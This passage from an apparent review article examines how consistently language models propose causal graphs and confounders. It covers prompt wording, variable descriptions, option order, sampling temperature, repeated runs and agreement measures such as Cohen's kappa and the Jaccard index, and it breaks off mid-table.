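Recognising a benchmark is also different from reproducing its graph. Half of the 26 networks scored 6 or more for identifiability from disguised names alone. The cheaper models that drew the graphs averaged an F1 of 0.56 on those 13 networks and 0.58 on the other 13. The comparison is confounded because the recognisable networks were larger (33 variables on average, against 24) and the auditor was a stronger model told to look for benchmarks. But it gives no sign that recognition raised the scores much. Kitson and Constantinou likewise found almost no correlation between identifiability and the benefit of combining the models' graphs with data.

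### An early experiment with synonyms

In 2023, Zečević and colleagues kept the variable names fixed and varied the wording of the question. They tested six small graphs with five synonymous wordings, including "Are X and Y causally related?" and "Does X cause Y?". GPT-3's graphs changed substantially with the wording. For a graph about health, its answers included 37% of the possible edges on average, with a spread of 28 percentage points. Luminous and OPT changed less, but their answers for the four smallest graphs included roughly 80% or more of the possible edges, so their consistency is not evidence of causal knowledge.

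Some wordings were only about whether two variables were related, while others were about a direction, so a careful respondent could reasonably answer them differently. The models are also long out of date, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

Another test in the same paper comes closer to testing synonymous variable names. The researchers used an OpenAI model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each possible edge, they looked up the most similar sentence in a collection of true causal statements and their reversals. Under all five wordings, the link from driving style to remaining fuel matched a statement about driving and fuel, so the model handled the different vocabulary. But under one wording, the closest match was the reversed statement, that a lack of fuel causes driving. A statement and its reversal use the same words, and similarity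 of meaning was a poor guide to direction.

### Codes and descriptions

Most people with a new dataset have to deal with abbreviated column names. Lyu and colleagues rewrote such names before running their main tests. In a network for diagnosing printer faults, "HrglssDrtnAftrPrnt" became "Hourglass Duration Too Long". Once the names were readable, descriptions of the variables added little. When the researchers removed the descriptions, MosaCD's F1 stayed the same on 8 of 13 networks and fell by at most 0.07 on the others. MosaCD also used data, so a model that sees only names may need descriptions more, as GPT-4o did on the milk filtration graph.

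Rewriting a coded variable name can also add information. The original name seems to stand for "hourglass duration after print", which is a measurement. The words "Too Long" in the rewritten name turn it into a fault, which is easier to place in a diagram of causes and symptoms.

A readable name can also give too little information. Zečević and colleagues used a small network in which a burglary or an earthquake sets off an alarm and two neighbours may phone. GPT-4 answered that it had no information about the people in "John calls" and "Mary calls", so it could not tell what would make them call. The answer was sensible, but it made the graph impossible to score.

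In November 2026, *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* measured the effect of descriptions on the Asia network at three levels:

1. names only
2. names with each variable's role and a brief description
3. richer information with explicit causal hints, unmeasured variables and details of confounding

The researchers asked each model two questions about every pair: how likely a direct causal edge was, and how likely it was that there was none. They set the temperature to 0 and used a decision threshold of 0.7. The two likelihoods should add up to 1, but the models' answers often did not. The researchers counted a pair as uncertain if the answers were inconsistent or borderline, and adjusted the usual scores accordingly:

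- adjusted precision = TP / (TP + FP + α × UN)
- adjusted recall = TP / (TP + FN + β × UE)

UN is the number of uncertain pairs without an edge in the reference graph, and UE is the number with one. The weights α and β set the penalty for uncertainty, from 0 (none) to 1 (the same as an error). Adjusted F1 is the harmonic mean of the two scores.

Suppose a model finds six of the eight edges in the Asia network, is uncertain about the other two, proposes one false edge and is uncertain about four pairs that have no edge. With both penalty weights at 0.5, adjusted precision is 6/9, adjusted recall is 6/7 and adjusted F1 is 0.75. With both weights at 0, adjusted F1 for the same answers is 0.92. GPT-4o's actual score fell by about 0.29 as the penalty rose to its maximum.

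With both weights at 0.5, the two models in the description experiment scored as follows:

| Model | Names only | Richest information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.293 | 0.842 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.706 | 0.824 |

The third level reveals part of the answer, and the paper describes portions of the graph as approximately recoverable from it. A model with little knowledge of lung disease can still copy a hint, which may be how GPT-4.1-mini caught up with the larger model. The names-only scores are better evidence of each model's own knowledge, and the larger model scored far higher on them. Even with the hints, several of the weaker models drew an edge from smoking to dyspnoea, although the information they received described the effect as indirect.

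On the Asia network, GPT-5.2 scored close to 1.00 on every adjusted measure, but the paper does not specify how much information the model had for those scores. Hints probably don't explain all of its lead, because it also had the highest median and the narrowest spread when the researchers varied the amount of information at random. However, Asia has only eight variables, and its graph has been public for decades. GPT-5.2 did worse on average than an empty graph on Babakov and Bugarín-Diz's 33 graphs, so its near-perfect result on Asia is a poor guide to how it would do on a new problem.

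Descriptions can also give away the answer less openly. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, a language model wrote the descriptions after seeing the true graph, and the researchers call this an upper-information condition, not realistic documentation. *MaSCoD* (2026) describes what each variable measures and how to read high and low values without stating any causal directions, but still cautions that such descriptions are not causally neutral.

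### What to check before trusting a graph

Having the model explain every variable in its own words before asking it for edges catches codes it has misread and names, like "John calls", that are too vague. The researcher can then correct any wrong explanations. Stating when and how each variable was measured also helps.

The next step is to look for names that already contain a causal claim. If a column is called "vaccine-induced coagulopathy", an arrow to it from the vaccine only repeats the claim in its name, whereas "coagulopathy" does not imply a cause. Variable descriptions can have the same problem, especially if the person or model that wrote them had already seen a proposed graph.

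If the variables come from a published study, researchers can test whether the model can list them from the study's name alone. Batool and colleagues ran a similar test on their benchmarks and found high recall only for the Sachs variables. Even if a model can't list the variables, the graph may still have been in its training data.

Finally, the prompt can be run again with aliases and no descriptions. A model that relies on meaning should return no graph or a nearly empty one. If it returns a full one, it guesses when it lacks information, and some edges in the original graph may be guesses too. Running the prompt with two or three sets of synonyms then shows which edges appear every time. Each version, including the original, needs several runs, because an edge can also disappear when the prompt is unchanged.

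## Asking the same causal question again, and in other words

A language model can answer the same causal question differently from one run to the next. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often.

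In *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024) ran the most direct test of repetition. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, which Kitson and Constantinou later used to get varied graphs. Huntington-Klein and Murray asked only about confounders, which affect two other variables, so each answer is a judgment about two causal links.

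### The Coronary Drug Project

The variables came from the Coronary Drug Project, a large trial of heart drugs that ran from 1965 to 1985. Its patients were men who had already had a heart attack. Among those given a placebo, death rates differed by 13.1 percentage points between the men who took it reliably and those who didn't.

A placebo is unlikely to save that many lives. More plausibly, men who were already very ill were both less likely to keep taking pills and more likely to die. To remove this kind of distortion, researchers have to list the confounders and adjust for them. Three groups of experts have done so for this trial:

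- In 1980, the trial's own researchers adjusted for their list of confounders, which reduced the gap only from 13.1 to 9.4 points.
- In 2016, Murray and Miguel Hernán revised the list. With better statistical methods, they reduced the gap to 2.5 points.
- In 2024, Julia Debertin, Murray and others consulted experts and drew a causal graph. They added variables such as depression and education, and removed others, such as heart rate and blood pressure during follow-up, because they found no evidence of a link.

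These lists supplied 112 of the 172 candidates that Huntington-Klein and Murray tested. The other 60 were variables the trial had recorded but no list included, such as blood type, hair loss and number of children. Alcohol use at the start of the trial and alcohol use during follow-up count as two candidates.

The Coronary Drug Project is a well-known trial, and the models' training data probably included descriptions of it. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude about confounding in the trial, both answers mentioned the placebo group, which was not in the question. But the main prompts did not name the trial and described only a group of people told to take "medication X".

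### A direct question and an indirect one

The direct version asked outright whether a variable was a confounder. For alcohol use, it ran roughly like this:

> Everyone in my data should be taking medication X, but some people don't. I want to know whether taking X affects their risk of death. Is alcohol use at the start of the study (A) not a confounder, (B) a confounder, or (C) are you not sure?

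The indirect version split this into two questions: whether alcohol use affects the decision to take X, and whether it affects mortality. Each had four options: a causal effect, a statistical relationship without causation, no relationship, and unsure. The researchers counted a variable as a confounder if the model chose one of the first two options for each question.

That rule is lenient. Short-sightedness could be statistically related to death and to pill-taking only because all three vary with age. Even if a model answered that neither relationship was causal, the rule would still count short-sightedness as a confounder. This probably helps explain why the indirect version produced so many confounders (89.5% of the candidates for Claude and 81.9% for GPT-4o, compared with 59.9% and 71.9% for the direct version).

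Some prompts contained three worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while others had no examples and asked only for the letter. GPT-4o and Claude each gave 13,760 answers between October and December 2024. The researchers also tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model built for multi-step reasoning, but asked it each question only once. OpenAI's content filter changed during the study and began to reject the prompts, so the researchers had to change the wording for the 60 unlisted variables.

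### Ten runs of the same prompt

The table shows how often a model classified a variable the same way in all ten runs, using the prompts with reasoning.

| Model | Direct question | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.4% | 40.1% |

Both models were less consistent on the 60 variables that no expert list included. Huntington-Klein and Murray also report percentages that exclude these variables, so the results for the 60 can be calculated by subtraction. On the indirect question, GPT-4o classified 54 of the 112 listed variables the same way all ten times, but only 15 of the 60 unlisted ones.

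The percentages in the table look worse than they are, because ten identical answers is a strict standard. If a model gives its usual answer with probability p in each run, the chance that n runs are all the same is

- pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model answers "yes" 95% of the time, the probability that ten independent runs all give the same answer is 0.95¹⁰ + 0.05¹⁰, or about 0.60. Although the model is quite reliable in any single run, about 40% of ten-run tests will include both "yes" and "no" answers.

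| Chance of the usual answer in one run | Two runs match | Five runs identical | Ten runs identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 91% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 82% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 68% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.2% |

Claude would get its 65.1% on the direct question if it gave its usual answer about 96% of the time for every variable. Someone who asked about each variable once would then get something other than the usual answer for about 7 of the 172 variables.

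But models are not equally steady on every variable. On the indirect question, GPT-4o split its ten classifications 5–5 or 6–4 for 39 variables (22.6% of the candidates). It classified 40.1% of the candidates the same way in all ten runs. If it had been equally steady on every variable, that rate would imply that it gave its usual answer about 91% of the time, and only one or two variables would have split so evenly. For the 39 that did, a single answer is little better than a coin toss, and a user who asks once can't tell which variables they are.

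GPT-4o's consistency could have dropped from 63.4% to 40.1% even if the indirect question was no harder for it, because an indirect classification combines two answers and either can vary. If each answer were as consistent as GPT-4o's direct answers, both would stay the same through ten runs for about 0.634 × 0.634 = 40% of variables. Claude was more consistent on the indirect question, perhaps because it nearly always answered "yes", linking 91.0% of the candidates to taking the medication and 93.7% to mortality.

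The answers vary partly because these prompts have the model explain its reasoning before choosing a letter. Each run produces a different explanation, which influences the choice. Huntington-Klein and Murray point out that the probabilities a model assigns to the letters at the end of one run are therefore no substitute for repeating the whole prompt.

### Cohen's kappa and the order of the options

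The researchers then compared versions of the question. They classified each variable by whether the model called it a confounder in none, some or all of the ten runs, and checked whether its class stayed the same between versions.

The share of matching classes can be misleading. Suppose that two versions of a question each produce a "yes" for 90% of variables, but have nothing else in common. They will still match 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 for two yeses plus 0.1 × 0.1 for two noes). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

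- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the two versions in the example matched on 84% of variables, kappa would be 0.02/0.18, or 0.11.

In the study, o1-preview's answers to the direct and indirect questions matched for 87.7% of the variables compared, but kappa was only 0.16. The model called so many variables confounders that about 85% of the answers would have matched by chance. The table gives kappa for each comparison.

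| What changed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct or indirect question | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Order of the options (direct) | 0.41 | 0.13 | not reported |
| With or without reasoning (direct) | 0.41 | 0.13 | not tested |
| With or without reasoning (indirect) | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

The low scores in the first row may partly reflect the rule for the indirect question, which accepts relationships that are not causal. Changing the order of the options is a cleaner test because it should make no difference. When the researchers moved only "Not sure" from the end of the list to the beginning, the class changed for 36.7% of variables with Claude and 65.7% with GPT-4o.

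Some of those changes would have happened even if the prompt had stayed the same. Over ten runs, a variable that a model calls a confounder 95% of the time has a 60% chance of landing in the "all" class and a 40% chance of landing in "some". Two batches of ten runs with an identical prompt would therefore put it in different classes 48% of the time. Huntington-Klein and Murray do not report a second batch of the unchanged prompt, which would have shown how much reclassification to expect. Given how often each model repeated itself, randomness could explain reclassification of at most about 45% of variables for Claude and 46% for GPT-4o, and the realistic figure is lower because models are steadier on some variables than on others. GPT-4o's 65.7% is well above its limit, but Claude's 36.7% is below its own, so much of Claude's reclassification could be ordinary variation.

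The complete reversals are better evidence. Moving one option changed the result from zero out of ten to ten out of ten, or the reverse, for about 8 variables (4.6%) with Claude and 28 (16.3%) with GPT-4o. Even if a model were equally likely to give either answer for a variable, this would happen by chance only about once in half a million tries. So the order of the options alone determined the answer for these variables. Repeating the original prompt would not have revealed this, because it produced the same answer every time.

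The two rows about reasoning are less trustworthy. A perfect match on the indirect question is hard to believe because GPT-4o's answers to an unchanged prompt varied for most variables. The scores for the direct question are identical to those for option order, which may be a coincidence. But both oddities could come from a mistake in processing the results.

### Variables that the experts rejected

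With the direct question and reasoning, the models included most of the 1980 confounders but agreed less with the later lists. They picked about 70% of the variables in the 2024 graph. They picked only 53–63% of those the 2024 experts had added, and were more likely to pick the variables those experts had removed.

The expert lists conflict with one another. The 2024 experts removed 19 of the 41 entries on the 1980 list, so a model that agreed perfectly with the 1980 researchers would disagree with the 2024 experts about those 19 entries.

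The 60 variables that no expert had chosen are a better test of whether the models could reject a variable as a confounder. Huntington-Klein and Murray report that Claude, when asked the indirect question, labelled 80–86% of expert-selected variables and 65–74% of expert-rejected ones as confounders. These figures probably count only variables that Claude labelled as confounders in all ten runs, since its average over all runs was higher, at 89.5%.

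A gap that small makes the answers nearly useless for choosing confounders. Given 100 variables that experts would select and 100 that they would reject, Claude would pick 83 of the first group and about 70 of the second, using the midpoints of those ranges. About 54% of its picks would be right, compared with 50% for picking at random.

Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable, though. Many of the 60 variables are side effects of the trial's active drugs, such as stomach pain and itching. They should not matter to men taking a placebo, but the prompt described X as a medication and did not mention a placebo. Stomach pain is an obvious reason to stop taking a medication, and it could also be a sign of serious illness. The rejected list also includes "cigarettes per day", apparently because the trial recorded it for only some patients, while "cigarette smoking" is on the expert lists.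 Swollen ankles and breathlessness at night were rejected too, although both can be signs of heart failure.

Huntington-Klein and Murray accept that the models might sometimes be right and the experts wrong. Their best reply is that GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent. If it had identified a confounder that the experts missed, it should have kept identifying it, but its answers to the indirect question varied for 45 of the 60 rejected variables. Consistency isn't evidence of being right either, since Claude repeated its answers more often on that question but labelled almost everything a confounder.

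### Verbs, voice and the order of the variables

Wording affected the results in one of the earliest tests of language models on causal edges. In *Can Large Language Models Build Causal Graphs?*, Long, Schuster and Piché (2023) tested GPT-3 on four small medical graphs. For each ordered pair of variables, they gave it two statements, one implying an arrow and one denying it, and checked which it scored higher. They varied the phrase that linked the variables and also tried adding "According to medical doctors" to the statements about risk. The table shows the share of pairs that GPT-3 got right.

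| Graph | "Causes" | "Increases the likelihood" | "Increases the risk" | Risk, "according to medical doctors" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Cancer | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Diabetes | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Obesity | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

No phrase was best for every graph. Citing doctors raised GPT-3's score on the cancer graph from 0.75 to perfect but halved its score on the diabetes graph. Citing "Big Pharma" instead lowered accuracy on three of the four graphs.

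The graphs have at most 12 ordered pairs each, so one changed answer moves a score by at least 8 points. The score for "increases the risk" on the obesity graph is 0.75 in one part of the paper and 0.67 in another, so differences of one answer mean little. The scores are also low. With several of the phrases, GPT-3 did worse than it would have by denying every arrow, which would be right at least half the time because a graph without cycles can have an arrow in at most one direction between two variables. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

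The order in which a prompt lists the variables can also affect a model's answer. Cai, Liu and Song (2024) noticed in *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* that models often assumed the first variable in a list causes the second and the second causes the third. To counter this, the researchers shuffled each list into 15 orders. The table shows the average F1 when the models were given variable names without data, with the standard deviation (a measure of spread) across the 15 orders.

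| Variables | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Family heights | 1.00 ± 0 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Concrete | 1.00 ± 0 | 0.97 ± 0.08 |
| Car fuel economy | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 0.72 ± 0.09 |
| Signalling proteins | 0.53 ± 0.17 | 0.47 ± 0.20 |
| Share prices | 0.40 ± 0.23 | 0.42 ± 0.46 |

The temperature was 0, so most of the spread should come from the order. Order made no difference to the answers about family heights, where parents' heights obviously affect their children's, but it mattered a great deal for share prices. GPT-4 Turbo's spread of 0.46 is close to the largest possible for an average of 0.42, so it must have got nearly everything right in some orders and nearly everything wrong in others. The models seem to have relied on order when the names gave them little information.

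The order in which a text mentions cause and effect also affects how models read causal statements. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) rewrote passages to put the effect before the cause. Some models then did markedly worse, especially when the passage only implied the causal link.

Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, compared active and passive phrasing. They took 276 causal claims from online arguments about climate change and had nine models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1, break each claim into chains of smaller steps. They then asked about every step in four ways. For a step from deforestation to soil erosion, the questions would be:

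- Does deforestation cause soil erosion?
- Is soil erosion caused by deforestation?
- Does soil erosion cause deforestation?
- Is deforestation caused by soil erosion?

The first two questions mean the same thing, and so do the last two. Disagreement between the active and passive versions ranged from 0.09 to 0.24 for the original direction and from 0.25 to 0.51 for the reversed one. The models answered "yes" to about half of the reversed steps. Some of those answers are defensible because climate processes can feed back on themselves. For example, warming melts ice, and the loss of ice causes more warming.

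The ranges combine two measures. One is the share of answers that differed. The other, Jaccard dissimilarity, leaves out steps that got a "no" both times. Suppose each version gets 50 yeses on 100 steps, and 35 steps get a "yes" both times. Then 30 answers differ, a disagreement of 0.30, but the Jaccard figure is 1 − 35/65 = 0.46. Reversed steps got many more noes, so the Jaccard measure makes them look less consistent.

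Allein and colleagues also asked each question only once. A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will disagree with itself on 18% of questions when asked twice in the same words. The disagreement for the original direction could therefore be ordinary variation. The higher figures show that the models answered less consistently about reversed steps, but not how much the passive voice contributed.

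One way to reduce inconsistency is to ask the same question in two ways and keep only the answers that agree. Searching for a single best prompt looks less promising, because Kumar and colleagues tried five prompt styles on 12 open-weight models in 2026 and found none consistently better. Worked examples or step-by-step reasoning often helped the models find more true edges, but without a comparable gain in precision.

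### Newer models

The models in the Coronary Drug Project study all date from 2024. Huntington-Klein and Murray published their code so that others could repeat the test with later models, but nobody seems to have done so.

The closest test of a 2026 model is in *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026). Li and Wei gave GPT-5.4 a description of an HIV trial with 24 clinical variables and asked it which to adjust for, a task much like picking confounders. Experts had chosen ten, and Li and Wei considered two of those essential: the patient's initial count of CD4 immune cells and any earlier antiretroviral treatment. Over 100 runs, GPT-5.4 chose each one 92% of the time. Llama 3 chose them in 15% and 7% of runs.

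That is a large improvement over Llama 3, but a variable that a model picks 92% of the time still has only a 43% chance of appearing in all ten of ten runs. GPT-5.4 also still included too many variables. Its average recall was 0.88 and its precision 0.57, so in a typical run it chose about 15 variables, of which nearly 9 were on the experts' list.

*Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models* (Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues, May 2026) repeated causal questions more directly, but with older models. The researchers asked 60 yes-or-no questions about HIV drugs five times each, such as whether adding a second drug would raise a patient's risk of muscle damage. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two sets of answers. GPT-4o scored 0.77 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96. Attaching a relevant document to the prompt made the answers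 less consistent, lowering the scores to 0.68 and 0.78.

Agreement between different models was lower. The highest agreement between two models from different companies was 0.52, for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. How a model was run also affected agreement. When Llama 3.3 answered through a chat platform, which kept earlier questions in the conversation, its agreement with its own answers to separate queries was only 0.63.

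Newer models' answers also vary between runs on related tasks that don't involve proposing causal edges. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 answered 16 questions about two research papers, 30 times each. The study reports 92.3% stability across individual responses, but GPT-5 gave the same answer every time for 11 of the 16 questions (69%). In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini gave the same rating in all five runs for 62% of items, and Gemini 3 did about as well.

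Order effects also persist. *Tampered ML* (October 2026) had models choose between original machine learning research and an altered version. Models often picked the original in one order but not in the other, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible effects. When it was right in only one order, its explanation still identified the real methodological problem 92% of the time, so it could find the flaw, but whether it did depended on which version came first.

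A rerun of the Coronary Drug Project test could fix two weaknesses of the original. If the prompt mentioned the placebo, it would be clearer whether a model that picks stomach pain is making a mistake. Running the unchanged prompt another ten times would separate the effect of reordering the options from ordinary variation between runs.

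## Sampling temperature, repeated graphs and majority votes

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature enters the formula as a divisor. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, then

- P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum covers all the tokens the model could pick. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, so the leading token gets a larger share.

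Suppose a model can only answer "yes" or "no", and at a temperature of 1.0 it answers "yes" 60% of the time. The odds of a "yes" are then 1.5 to 1, and a temperature of T raises them to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.2, the odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so the model answers "yes" about 88% of the time. The table also shows a model that is almost undecided and one that is fairly sure.

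| "Yes" at 1.0 | At 0.7 | At 0.2 | At 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 100% |
| 60% | 64% | 88% | 100% |
| 90% | 96% | over 99.9% | 100% |

At temperature zero, all three models answer "yes" every time. Their scores still reflect their uncertainty, but a user can no longer see it by repeating the prompt.

The answer at a temperature of zero may not be the one the model gives most often at 1.0, because many prompts ask for an explanation first. Suppose the explanation can open in three ways. One has a 40% probability and leads to "yes", and the other two have 30% each and lead to "no". At zero the model always takes the 40% opening and answers "yes", but at 1.0 it answers "no" 60% of the time.

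### Why answers vary even at zero

KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026), in *DMCD*, set the temperature of GPT-5.2 to zero and still got different graphs from one run to the next. They attribute this to the software and the servers that run the model. One known cause is that computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a token's score. Companies process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change that order. This can change which token the model picks only when the top scores are almost equal, but once it picks a different token, the rest of its answer can change too.

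Some companies let users fix the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, and attach a "system fingerprint" to each answer. *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, which covers medical uses of language models, reports that experiments got different responses even when the fingerprint was the same. The review recommends running an open model on one's own computers, locking its version and logging every setting.

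Researchers can get some measure of uncertainty at a temperature of zero by varying the wording of the question. *Large Language Models are Effective Priors for Causal Graph Discovery* (2024) ran Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B at zero and asked about each link with 20 different causal verbs. A model that only slightly favours an edge may change its answer when the verb changes. The drawback is that the verbs differ slightly in meaning.

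### Graphs at three temperatures

Most researchers choose one temperature and keep it. *Integrating Large Language Models in Causal Discovery* (2024), for example, used 0.7 throughout and left the best setting as an open question. Verma, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) did compare temperatures in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors*. They prompted GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o with pairs and triplets of variables from the Asia network and from Earthquake, a five-variable network about a burglar alarm. The table shows GPT-4o's average SHD and standard deviation.

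| Network | Prompt | Temperature 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Empty graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Pairs | 2.0 ± 0.0 | 2.2 ± 0.4 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 4 |
| Earthquake | Triplets | 4.8 ± 0.4 | 4.4 ± 0.5 | 6.2 ± 0.8 | 4 |
| Asia | Pairs | 11.2 ± 0.4 | 11.6 ± 0.5 | 11.8 ± 0.4 | 8 |
| Asia | Triplets | 19.0 ± 0.6 | 19.2 ± 0.8 | 26.2 ± 1.7 | 8 |

Temperature made almost no difference to the graphs built from pairs, but those built from triplets got clearly worse between 0.5 and 1.0. On Asia, GPT-4o found all eight true edges and added about 26 false ones. That is about 34 edges among only 28 pairs of variables, so some pairs must have had arrows in both directions. GPT-3.5-turbo's scores hardly changed with temperature, and on Asia they were slightly better at 1.0 than at zero.

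For GPT-4o, the choice between pairs and triplets mattered more than the temperature. On Asia, its triplet graphs were worse than its pairwise graphs at every temperature, and both were worse than an empty graph. The two networks are small and the two models are old, so these results don't settle which temperature suits a current model.

### Measuring how much two graphs share

Verma and colleagues' standard deviations describe the scores, not the graphs. One way to describe the graphs is to count how often each edge appears. If Smoker → Cancer appears in all five runs and Smoker → Dyspnoea in two, their edge frequencies are 100% and 40%. Statisticians also count edges when they learn graphs from data. *Factors Associated With the Level of Trust in Health Information Robots* resampled its survey data 1,000 times, learned a graph from each sample and kept the edges that appeared often enough.

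A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of how often the model produces an edge. An edge that appears in seven of ten runs could have a true frequency from about 40% to 89%.

The other common measure is the Jaccard index, which compares two sets of edges, A and B:

- J = (edges in both A and B) / (edges in A or B or both)

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical graphs and 0 for graphs with no edge in common. With more than two runs, researchers average it over all pairs of runs. It falls quickly as edges become less reliable. If every edge that ever appears does so in 80% of runs, two runs will have a Jaccard index of about 0.67. If every edge appears in 50% of runs, the index will be about 0.33. For comparison, *Shaky Structures* (2025) reports a median of 0.25 between the graphs that two different data-driven algorithms learned from the same data.

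Two graphs can have identical scores and a Jaccard index of zero. Take two runs on the cancer network:

| Run A | Run B |
|---|---|
| Pollution → Cancer (correct) | Cancer → XRay (correct) |
| Smoker → Cancer (correct) | Cancer → Dyspnoea (correct) |
| Smoker → Dyspnoea (false) | Smoker → XRay (false) |
| Pollution → Dyspnoea (false) | Pollution → XRay (false) |

Each graph has two of the four true edges and two false ones. Both have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.50 and an SHD of 4. A paper that reported only these scores would give a standard deviation of zero, although smoking causes cancer in run A and has no effect on it in run B.

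Such a complete mismatch is possible only when scores are mediocre. Two graphs that each contain three of the four true edges must share at least two of them, and two perfect graphs are identical. But most F1 scores for name-based discovery are well below 1, so graphs can differ considerably.

Xie, Fang and Hu (2026) found a similar pattern in *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, where four models extracted links between drugs, genes and diseases from the same 9,978 abstracts. Experts judged 87% to 97% of each model's sampled links correct, and the differences were within the margin of error. Yet the Jaccard index between any two models' graphs was 0.06 to 0.11. The study compared different models, and not all the links were causal, but it shows that models with similar accuracy can produce graphs with few edges in common.

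A low Jaccard index can also mean that one graph is larger than the other. To check this, *LoCo* (2026) adds a measure that divides the number of shared edges by the size of the smaller graph. It compares graphs that four models produced to show which labels can apply to the same image. The Jaccard index ranged from 36% to 70%, but the second measure ranged from 80% to 94%, so most edges in the smaller graphs also appeared in the larger ones. *LoCo* also reports both measures for five repeated runs of GPT-5.5, and a study of causal graphs would need to do the same for its own repeated runs.

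### Studies that repeat the whole graph

Three studies from 2026 repeat their runs and report the spread in F1.

| Study | Model | Temperature | Runs | Standard deviation of F1 | Shared edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KaPatel and colleagues | GPT-5.2, with data | 0 | 10 | 0.02–0.19 | not reported |
| Batool and colleagues | GPT-4o, with data | 0.1 for judgments, 0 for checks | 5 | 0.01–0.05 | not reported |
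| *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* | GPT-4o-mini | 0.7 | 5 | 0.03–0.10 | one path only |

Other papers give no more information about edges. *MaSCoD* reports means and standard deviations over three runs of GPT-5.4. *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) repeats only the step in which a model reweights the output of data-driven algorithms. It runs that step five times at a temperature of 1.0 and also reports only scores. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025) describes a plan for comparing repeated runs but leaves the results to a later paper.

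#### Ten runs of GPT-5.2

KaPatel and colleagues had GPT-5.2 draft a graph from names and descriptions, then revise it based on statistical tests on data. F1 averaged 0.75 on a six-variable weather dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.02. It averaged 0.42 on seven variables from a computer messaging system, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

They suggest that a wide spread is a sign of ambiguous descriptions, and compare it to the way human experts draw somewhat different graphs. Ambiguity is a plausible cause, but it can't be the only one. They tested the messaging system twice, with the same data prepared in two ways, and the standard deviation was 0.19 in one version and 0.09 in the other, though the descriptions were presumably the same both times.

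Another of their tests shows how a small spread in F1 can mislead. They replaced the 33 variable names in a simulated chemical plant with neutral ones and removed the descriptions. Average F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.07, and its standard deviation fell from 0.04 to 0.006. But the standard deviation of SHD rose from 3.5 to 51, so the number of errors varied far more from run to run even though F1 was consistently low.

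#### Five runs of GPT-4o and Qwen3

Batool and colleagues also ran models without data. Given only the variable names of the milk filtration network, which has ten edges, GPT-4o averaged a precision of 0.40, a recall of 0.04 and an SHD of 9.6 over five runs. These averages and their spreads are possible only if GPT-4o proposed one correct edge in each of two runs and returned an empty graph in the other three.

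When given only variable names, Qwen3-8B had exactly the same precision, recall and SHD in all five runs on every graph, so it probably drew the same graph each time. The repeated graph could still be poor, as on the Alzheimer's network, where the model found one of the 17 edges in every run.

In their combined method, GPT-4o labels each possible edge ten times at a temperature of 0.1, and a label needs at least seven of the ten votes. By the softmax formula, a model that gives one of two labels 60% of the time at a temperature of 1.0 will give it 98% of the time at 0.1, if it states the label before any explanation. At 0.1, one label would almost always get at least seven votes, compared with about 44% of the time at 1.0. Ten votes at such a low temperature are therefore a poor measure of the model's confidence.

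#### Five runs at a temperature of 0.7

The graph-of-thoughts researchers had GPT-4o-mini draft several complete graphs, called branches, then merge and edit the best ones. They compared this method with pairwise and breadth-first prompting. They also checked one path in the Alzheimer's graph. In the reference graph, sex affects brain volume, which affects the score on a mental ability test, with no direct edge from sex to the score. For each run, they estimated the effect of sex on the score from the model's graph and 100 rows of data. The estimate from the reference graph is −0.57.

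| Prompting | F1 | Runs with the correct path | Runs with a false direct edge | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
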